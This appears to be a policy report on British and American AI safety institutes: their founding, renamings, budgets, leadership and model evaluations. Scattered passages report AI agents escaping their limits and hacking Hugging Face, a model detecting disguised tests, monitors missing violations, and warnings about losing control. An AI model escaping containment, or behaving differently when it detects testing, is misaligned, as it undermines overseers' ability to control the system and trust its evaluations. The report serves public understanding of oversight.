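Governments that founded institutes for prestige would likely have announced them when other governments were watching. Six of the ten announcements in the table (the British, American, South Korean, Singaporean, Indian and French) came during a summit or in the fourteen days before one. For the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, these periods cover about 48 of the roughly 770 days from mid-October 2023 to late November 2025. If the announcement dates were unrelated to the summits, we would expect fewer than one of the ten to fall in these periods.

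The count falls to five if France's founding is dated to the evaluation centre it had by 2024. Including opening dates would strengthen the pattern, because Canada's institute opened nine days before the Network's launch in San Francisco and South Korea's opened six days after it.

Summits clearly affected when governments founded institutes, but it is less clear that they affected the decision to found one. Ministers who are about to meet their counterparts look for something to announce, and a summit gives officials a deadline for work already under way. Governments that wanted to take part in joint testing would also have chosen these dates, because their prospective partners were at the summits.

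None of the later founders with a known budget matched Britain's £100 million, and several built their institutes from existing staff and laboratories. This fits a wish to belong to the group better than a wish to lead it. At the founding stage, then, competition for rank was mostly between Britain and the United States, and only Britain spent much on it.

Alarm over new models explains the British taskforce well. Britain created it soon after ChatGPT's release, before there was a summit to prepare for or a foreign institute to compete with. In the foreword to the institute's founding paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", but she named no rival state and described surprise at the technology itself. Without a foreign audience, Britain would probably still have had a team testing frontier models, but it might not have called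 that team a global hub or announced it as the world's first less than a week before the summit.

Alarm about new AI models explains the later institutes less well, since there is no reason to expect it to peak in the fortnight before a summit. It probably contributed indirectly, by persuading governments to hold the summits.

AI companies made the institutes easier to found. They had promised the taskforce access to their models months before Bletchley, and Sunak paired the announcement with a promise not to rush into regulation, which gave the companies another reason to help. In the British press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that governments' ability to measure models was critical to managing the models' risks. But these are signs of approval after the decision, and no public evidence shows that companies asked for the institutes. New leaders explain even less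 about the first three institutes, since Sunak, Biden and Kishida had each been in office for at least a year.

Australia is the hardest case for an explanation based on prestige or imitation alone. When it announced its AI Safety Institute, it already belonged to the Network and no summit was due for at least two months. It also chose a name with "safety" in it, although Britain and the United States had both dropped the word from their institutes' names earlier that year.

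## Why did Britain rename its institute, and what changed?

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said that its work "won't change", but in the same announcement he gave the institute a new team and ruled out work on two subjects. Most of its research continued. Larger changes came in the second half of 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the institute more money and a role in drafting international standards, and had it publish the warnings it gave him.

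### The founding remit

At its launch in November 2023, the institute had a wide remit, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of people losing control of AI altogether. The UK government argued in the institute's founding paper that the state should do this work because companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and because only governments could test for national-security risks, which requires very sensitive knowledge.

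Security officials were involved early. According to an AI Security Institute progress report from before the renaming, its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a senior national security official, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute also grew quickly. The technology ministry employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and about a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

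### What Kyle announced

The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks that the new name is meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study crime jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

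The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory (Dstl), the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release doesn't explain what work on freedom of speech would have involved. The phrase probably refers to misinformation, since a government body that studies false claims can appear to judge what people may say.

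Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that over the previous 18 months AI systems had become clearly more capable in ways that mattered for national security, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He cited no survey for the claim about public expectations. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

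In the letter, Kyle cited an international scientific report led by Bengio and warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. So loss of control, the most extreme risk in the founding remit, stayed in the mandate, although the press release does not mention it.

### Did the work change?

In his written statement to Parliament, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle went further than "won't change" and said the new name better reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on". The table compares the founding remit with Kyle's statements and with what the institute has done since.

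| Subject | Founding remit, 2023 | Kyle's statements, February 2025 | Work since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Named as a priority | Continued, with Dstl as a partner |
| Cyber-attacks | Included | Named as a priority | Regular tests of how far models can help attackers |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | New criminal misuse team | Research with the Home Office |
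| Bias | Included | Excluded | Not among the research areas the institute gives as examples |
| Misinformation and influence | Included | "Freedom of speech" excluded | Research on how AI influences people |
| Loss of control | Included | Absent from the press release, present in the letter and statement | Research on alignment, control and oversight |

In May 2025 the institute published its first research agenda since the renaming. The trade association techUK (2025) summarised its three priorities as the most pressing security risks, better evaluation methods, and the alignment and control of AI systems. Alignment means getting a system to behave as its makers intend, and control means keeping it in check even if it doesn't. Both address dangers from the models themselves, and most researchers would call this work safety.

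Later publications also go beyond weapons, hacking and crime. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in text and speech. The test is somewhat relevant to fraud, but the institute filed it under "Human Influence". A month earlier, the institute had published an article on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

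The clearest loss is the institute's responsibility for bias. The AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and control as examples of its research areas. Kyle's letter assigned bias to other parts of the ministry, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. As Kyle described them, these programmes do not test frontier models. If a new model gave worse medical advice to some ethnic groups, the government body with the best access to the model would no longer be responsible for checking for such bias.

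"Won't change" was therefore roughly true of the institute's daily work but misleading about its mandate. If the institute had done little on bias, as the written statement implies, the exclusion ended few projects, but it also prevented the institute from taking up the subject later. Kyle's wording also makes it harder to attribute every later change to the new name. According to the AI Security Institute's research agenda, the programme has evolved in response to AI's capabilities and risks, as well as "government and international priorities".

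### Why Britain changed the name

Kyle and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, presented the new name as a clearer description of the job the institute already had. In the press release Hogarth said, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". The early advisory board and the founding paper's argument about sensitive knowledge support their claim, but the founding remit included bias, which a body set up only for security would not have covered.

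A narrower remit is also easier to defend. People disagree about what counts as bias and which false claims a government should worry about, but almost nobody wants a chatbot to help someone make a nerve agent. An institute that avoids those disputes gives politicians fewer reasons to close it or change its leadership.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI in defence. She argued that such models have security weaknesses of their own, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate this, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She thought evaluation had to be insulated from partnerships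 with industry.

Hogarth's remark came out with the announcement, so it wasn't a reply to Khlaaf, and it doesn't address her criticism. An institute can focus on security from its first day and still be too lenient with the companies that supply its models. Khlaaf's statement doesn't mention bias, which shows that critics of the renaming objected to different things.

A third explanation is that Britain wanted to move closer to Washington. The evidence for it is mostly dates and wording. Three days before the announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's closing statement, and Vice President Vance had told that summit that AI must remain free from ideological bias. On the day of the renaming, Vance told the Munich conference that free speech was in retreat in Britain and across Europe. Kyle's press release cannot have been a response to a speech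 given the same day, but American complaints about European speech rules were already familiar.

The American institute kept "safety" in its name until June 2025, so Britain did not copy the American change, though it may have anticipated it. Kyle's statement to Parliament also praises American companies, saying they have "led the way in taking security risks seriously". But Kyle does not give American wishes as a reason in any of his three texts, and he would have had little need to warn Parliament about danger from the models themselves if he had wanted only to please the Trump administration.

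A fourth explanation is that the change was a message to investors, and much of the evidence for this comes from the government itself. It promised to "unleash growth" in the title of its press release, and argued in the text that better security would raise public confidence, leading more people and firms to use AI and helping the economy. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A promise that the institute would stay out of bias and speech removed one possible source of trouble for AI companies.

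These explanations overlap, but the exclusion of "freedom of speech" helps to separate them. Fear of weapons and hacking explains why ministers would add a crime team and defence partners, but not why they would announce what the institute would not study. They could have moved staff to more urgent work without saying so. The announcement makes more sense if ministers wanted to reassure somebody, whether in Washington, in the AI companies or among British voters, but Kyle's texts don't show whom.

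The change of government is a weaker explanation. Labour ministers, who had taken office in July 2024, seven months before the renaming, may have wanted a new name for a Conservative prime minister's creation, but they kept the institute's chair and most of its programme. Competition for prestige is also hard to find in the exclusions. A government seeking recognition as the leader in AI safety would have had little reason to drop "safety" from the name, unless it cared most about recognition from the United States.

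### Money and place in government

Burnham, also from the Labour Party, became prime minister in July 2026. By September, Kanishka Narayan was attending cabinet as AI minister. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Onwurah, is addressed to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The institute's website still lists it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it began, but the site may be out of date and the institute may have moved to the new department. Either way, it now works closely with the centre of government. Its name appears beside the Cabinet Office's on announcements, and on 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

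The institute is close to ministers but has been slow to answer to Parliament. In September 2026, the chair of a UK Parliament committee complained that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away.

Its largest known funding increase came in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. The institute's budget is around $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's. If that figure excludes the new money, the £120 million would fund roughly two more years at the existing rate.

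Larger figures in ministers' statements may cover more than the institute. The Prime Minister's Office cites another £500 million in the Budget, but this also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's share is a little under a quarter.

### The October measures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Onwurah asked Narayan in her letter whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

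Narayan set out the government's plans on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilot projects that used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. The government decided to extend both projects. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers would also consider how companies should report serious incidents and near misses, possibly through a cyber security bill already in progress.

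These measures gave the institute a role in preparing for emergencies, in addition to its testing. They also made loss of control, which the 2025 press release had left out, a leading concern of government policy. The timing favours the security explanation, because the measures address the kind of failure that had happened three months earlier.

Narayan's speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate, initially with four inspectors, to enforce them. Narayan concluded that new laws need expert institutions behind them, and he praised the institute for bringing together more than a hundred technical experts.

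Unlike the factory inspectors, the institute has no law to enforce, and this is its main weakness. Narayan said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", but the institute's immediate task was the softer one of helping to shape a shared understanding of technical standards.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day and had the letter published that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), by the MP who had asked the question, contains the transcript.

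In the first passage, the directors write that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that this seems to be speeding up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. In the second, they say they believe, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

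The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes the letter's judgement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The directors saw no reliable evidence that those techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. Their caution contrasts with the easy approval that Khlaaf feared in 2025, although she was concerned with particular military uses and the letter deals with frontier AI in general.

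The letter also drew on the institute's measurements. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the older rate, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five months.

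ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), an anonymous German blog, gives more of the letter's figures. By its account, Anthropic reported that AI now leads 26 per cent of the company's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's researchers each direct nearly six working days of effort by AI agents for every day they work themselves. On one internal Anthropic system, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity, of which people read about 50.

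The blog also describes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. In 85 per cent of runs, the model detected that it was being tested, even though the evaluators had tried to disguise the tests. When monitoring another model, it missed 19 per cent of known violations, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. If these figures are right, they are a problem for the institute's methods, because a model that can detect a test may behave better in testing than in use.

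Much of this evidence came from the companies. The institute can measure hacking ability itself, but it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI to learn how much of their research is now done by AI. If a company stopped sharing these figures, the government would know much less about the letter's central risk.

Burnham was also firmer than the directors. He told the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own comment between the two quotations. On the day the letter came out, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explained that people still set research priorities at AI companies and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

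### British leadership and threats to Britain

Ministers justify the institute mainly by citing threats. Kyle named weapons, hacking and crime, and Narayan spoke of making Britain one of the hardest countries to attack with AI. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also linked AI to an attack that had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

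Ministers claim leadership as well as citing threats, most strongly when they are announcing money or addressing other countries. The Treasury said the £120 million was meant to keep Britain "at the forefront" of understanding AI. In the same announcement, Narayan said that a new biosecurity laboratory, separate from the institute, would "ensure Britain leads the world in AI safety and security". In his October speech, he placed the institute's scientists in a tradition that began with the wartime codebreakers of Bletchley Park. Kyle's statement to Parliament called for democracies to maintain "our leadership in AI", a claim about a group of countries rather than Britain alone.

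Burnham was more modest about Britain but just as proud of the institute. He said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom, but called the institute "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. New leaders who want to break with the past seldom praise an opponent's creation, so Burnham's arrival only partly explains the institute's larger role. He also had reason to value it because Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

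Fear of attack would justify most of the institute's present mandate even if no other government were watching. Britain would still want to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network and need a plan for AI agents that escape their limits. Foreign opinion matters more for the institute's newest tasks, proposing standards for the G20 and offering its expertise to other countries. These tasks also have a security purpose, since Britain alone cannot control models built in California or China, but they depend on other governments believing that the institute is worth listening to.

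## Why has the United States renamed its institute twice?

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name four months after the British institute did the same. This change came with a new mission. In the autumn of 2026, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a presidential order about vocabulary that applied to the whole executive branch. Its duties stayed the same.

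### The mission before and after June 2025

Under President Biden, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that its purpose was to reduce the risks of AI models. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Kelly's plans focused on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognize it. By November the institute was also working on national security through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce it set up and chaired that included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. NIST, the national standards agency, has housed the institute under all three names. Its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents the taskforce's work as a way to "maintain American leadership in AI development" and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology.

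Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new centre on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never regulated or censored anyone, and its guidance was voluntary, so his complaint makes more sense as an attack on Biden's AI policy in general.

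| Subject | Before June 2025 | Commerce Department's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks, with other agencies | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", with other agencies |
| Adversaries | Prevent them from misusing American technology | Evaluate their AI systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence, and assess the state of international competition |
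| Foreign governments | Work with allies towards a level playing field for companies | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology |
| Standards | Guidelines and standards | Voluntary standards, and American "dominance" of international ones |
| Industry | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government |
| Social harms | Labelling of AI-made content, discrimination by algorithms | Not mentioned |

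Security testing changed least, but the phrase "demonstrable risks" favours dangers that evaluators can show in a test over those that researchers only predict. The American statement omits loss of control, which Peter Kyle had kept in the British mandate that February.

The centre's duties concerning adversaries grew. Biden's officials had worried about what hostile states might do with American technology, while Lutnick also wanted the centre to study how capable those states' own systems are, who is adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways in for an outsider). The centre now had to assess the state of international AI competition too.

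The duty to resist foreign regulation was new. A testing body can help with this, for example by showing a foreign regulator that one of its required tests measures nothing useful. But the duty also gives the centre a reason to play down dangers in American models, because foreign governments could cite a bad result as grounds for regulating them.

A government might want to dominate international standards for commercial reasons alone. If an international standard for measuring hacking ability copied the American method, American developers would already have their results, while foreign developers might have to rerun their tests. This advantage doesn't depend on anyone admiring the United States. But other countries have to accept the standard, and they are more likely to do so if they trust the people who wrote it. Announcing "dominance" as the goal probably makes that trust harder to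 win.

Making the institute industry's main contact was partly a change of emphasis, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to work with the old institute on safety evaluations. Companies now had one office to approach when they wanted a model tested, but that office was expected both to find fault with their products and to help them deal with the government.

### A draft name and a slow change of vocabulary

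Shortly before Lutnick's announcement, Axios reported that the administration planned to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. According to a source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the centre would have kept most of its responsibilities, including international work. More than four months into the new administration, then, the planned name still included "safety", and the institute still existed, having narrowly avoided deep cuts.

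The draft name also gives some reason to doubt that prestige was the main motive. It included "leadership", a claim to high rank, but the final name dropped that word along with "safety". If the administration had mainly wanted other governments to recognise its centre as the leader, it would probably have kept "leadership".

NIST took almost another year to remove "safety" from the name of a related group, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The group became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in late May 2026. NIST said the change would "reflect the group's newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption. The National (2026) reported that NIST also tied the change to President Trump's AI action plan and said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work. All six of the consortium's new task groups deal with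 measuring and evaluating AI.

Commentators disagreed about how much the first renaming meant. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation instead called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Each description fits part of the renaming announcement. The security tests continued, but the duties towards foreign governments and industry changed much as Carvao described.

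### How AI became "super intelligence"

President Trump was still using the ordinary term on 2 June 2026, when he signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

In September Trump proposed a new name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". The poll left out the existing name, so it could not show whether anyone wanted a change. In a YouGov poll that included it, 53 per cent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

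Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) on 29 September. The order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. It also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

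The order's legal effect is narrower than its language. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that it does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Only Congress can change the definition in federal law. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for a new definition.

Until Congress acts, "super intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence." That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity qualifies. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a still-hypothetical system that outperforms the best human minds in virtually every field.

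The centre had its new name by early November, within six weeks of the order. No statute set out its duties or fixed its name, so the administration could change both without Congress. The new name changes more than the order required, since simply swapping the terms would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". It also puts innovation before standards and adds the word "advancing", which suggests a body that promotes the technology as well as measuring it. The reason may simply be that this wording gives an acronym that looks and sounds much like the old one.

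### Reasons and objections

The order justifies the change on the grounds that American systems now far exceed what anyone imagined when the old term came into use, and that they increasingly "amplify human ingenuity" rather than imitate it. On the day of the signing, Trump said that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he also linked the new name to keeping the American lead over China.

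Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, gives a domestic explanation. Political and business leaders feared that public hostility to AI and data centres would slow the industry, and the new label was part of their attempt to shift attention away from that hostility. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Representatives of some AI companies said privately that they would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies, but others did not expect the term to spread further.

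Jason Blazakis raises a more serious objection in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). He argues that Trump has entered a dispute over superintelligence by adopting the word as a compliment. Optimists expect superintelligence to bring extraordinary scientific and economic progress, while others fear that people could not control it and might not survive it.

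Other critics refuse to use the term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached, or was close to, superintelligence in the usual sense. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Trump has called people who keep the old term "the enemy".

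Federal agencies have mostly complied, but inconsistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that one State Department page used both terms. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence", but half of the twelve science projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

Lieu's distinction matters to a testing body. If the centre ever needed to warn ministers or the public that a model was approaching superintelligence, it would have no separate official word for that. Readers would learn nothing from a headline warning of "super intelligence", because every system the centre tests now has that name. Its evaluators can still describe what a model can do, and a precise description is more useful than a label.

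### What stayed the same

The mission statement barely changed with the second renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties in the same order as Lutnick's June 2025 announcement, including "dominance" of international standards and resistance to foreign regulation. The duties differ only in that "SI" replaces "AI" throughout and the centre now works with "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The second change may reflect a reorganisation inside the agency.

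Several lines of work have continued under successive names. The TRAINS taskforce started under the AI Safety Institute and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Testing agreements with developers date back to 2024. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported, citing two sources, that the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. It also had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, a year after the word "safety" was removed from its name.

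The centre has also kept producing guidance since the second renaming. NIST is asking for comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives someone attempting a task. The guidelines that the institute drafted in 2024 also addressed misuse. Another new publication covers preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. NIST records that it and the centre had already planned a workshop on managing AI incidents while the centre was called CAISI. The subject has become more urgent since OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. It also falls outside the three examples of "demonstrable risks" in the centre's mission statement.

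### Three leaders in four months

The centre's leadership has been far less stable than its work. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became its director, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, one of the companies the centre tests.

Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that the White House had ousted both men, citing press reports, and asked why. A temporary appointment could explain why Fall left after three months, but not why no permanent successor was ready.

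Arvind Raman has been acting director since then. He also runs all of NIST, a job he began on 30 June 2026, according to NIST (2026). When Fall left, the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November, more than three months later.

These changes came while the centre was losing influence. In May, Transformer reports, the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The administration also used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but the findings appear to have had little effect on the decision.

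### The budget and the gap with Britain

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress provides $10 million a year, the figure ABC News used in November 2026. The centre is also spending a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund over two years, and Transformer includes half of it in its figure of about $15 million for the year.

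The loan also explains most of the disagreement about the gap with Britain. ABC News puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British budget is almost six times as large. A British budget of about $85 million would fit both claims, since it is 8.5 times the American budget without the loan ($10 million) and 5.7 times the budget with it ($15 million). The sixfold gap reflects what the two institutes can spend this year, but the eightfold gap is a better guide to the future because the loan will run out.

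Neither comparison shows how the £120 million (roughly $160 million) that Britain announced in October will change the gap. If Britain spread that money over four years and added it to the existing budget, the British institute would have about twelve times the centre's regular funding.

The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, and still has more money per employee. The difference seems to show in its results. Two American companies, OpenAI (for GPT-5.6) and Anthropic (for Mythos and Fable), each published safety documentation listing several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. This evidence is imperfect, since companies choose what to publish and the centre may have reported problems privately.

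Some American lawmakers want to narrow the gap. A House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A June draft of the bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

### The White House reporting line

Critics are worried by the informal request that the centre's officials report to a White House office, according to ABC News. They fear that decisions about cyber-attacks and biological weapons could become political, and that officials could change or soften findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan experts would make such policy.

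Supporters reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos and Fable episode gives them some support, because the centre's formal place inside a standards agency had left it with little say in the decision. But the events of 2026 support the critics more strongly. The White House had removed one director and the administration had stopped the centre's reports before anyone described the new reporting line.

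Britain shows that an institute can be close to the head of government without being silenced. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Andy Burnham published the institute's warnings about loss of control. Leung's two roles are public and the British institute still publishes, whereas the reported American arrangement is informal and outsiders cannot see whether a finding changed between the laboratory and the White House.

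### Party, faction or prestige?

The change of government best explains the first renaming. It came less than five months after Trump returned to office, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. The new name dropped the previous administration's vocabulary while the security tests continued, as one would expect when a new government takes over an existing body. A wish to help industry is also consistent with the new name and with the centre's role as industry's main contact. The two motives are hard to separate because the new government had also promised a friendlier approach to AI companies.

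Competition with other states influenced the 2025 mission, especially the parts about standards and adversaries. But much of that competition was for markets and security rather than prestige. The mission was also less of a break than the word "dominance" suggests, since the Biden administration had also cited American leadership to justify the old institute.

The second renaming took place under the same president and commerce secretary, so a change of government cannot explain it. Prestige is a more plausible explanation, since Trump first proposed the name in front of the world's governments at the United Nations and then linked it to the lead over China. But most of the evidence suggests he was addressing a domestic audience. He put the choice to his followers and complained that people might think the technology a hoax, and opposition to data centres was hurting some candidates five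 weeks before congressional elections. He would have had good reason to want a more flattering word even if no other government had been watching. The order also applied to every agency, so the centre's new name is poor evidence of what anyone wanted from the centre.

Rivalry between factions in Washington explains the centre's loss of influence better than it explains either name. Transformer reports that people with access to the president fought over Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to restore access to the models, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed demands closer to those of David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. An independent finding from the centre could have strengthened or weakened any of them, so each side had a reason to care who ran it. However,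 only Burns's removal has a reported link to the dispute with Anthropic.

The institute's annual appropriation has stayed the same under all three names, which is the best evidence that the United States has not sought prestige through testing. Kennedy's government, by contrast, spent billions on the Moon programme to win prestige. The Trump administration may want recognition for American AI itself, but the companies that build the models can win that without a larger testing centre.

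## Does national rivalry decide which models are tested?

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan required the American centre, then called CAISI, to evaluate frontier models from China "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". It was to publish the results "as appropriate", according to the text Khanna quoted to Lutnick a year later. The centre's June 2025 mission had referred only to "adversaries", whereas the plan named China and specified a test that American models were very unlikely to do badly on.

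According to NIST, the plan also gave the centre the job of working with leading American developers. The centre has since tested models from both countries, but the six assessments of particular models it released after the plan came out, one of them with UK AISI, were all about Chinese models. Rivalry with China has clearly affected which results the United States publishes. It has had less effect on which models the evaluators test, and there is little sign that anyone has manipulated the scores.

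### Five assessments in ten months

| Chinese model | Published | American models compared | Main result | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark; much weaker safeguards | Tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model yet; behind in hacking and software | Tested |
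| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind; often cheaper | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Probably the best open-weight model; mixed safeguards | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | The strongest American models at hacking | Well behind in hacking; safeguards allowed misuse | Not tested |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results of the first assessment, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap in ability was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

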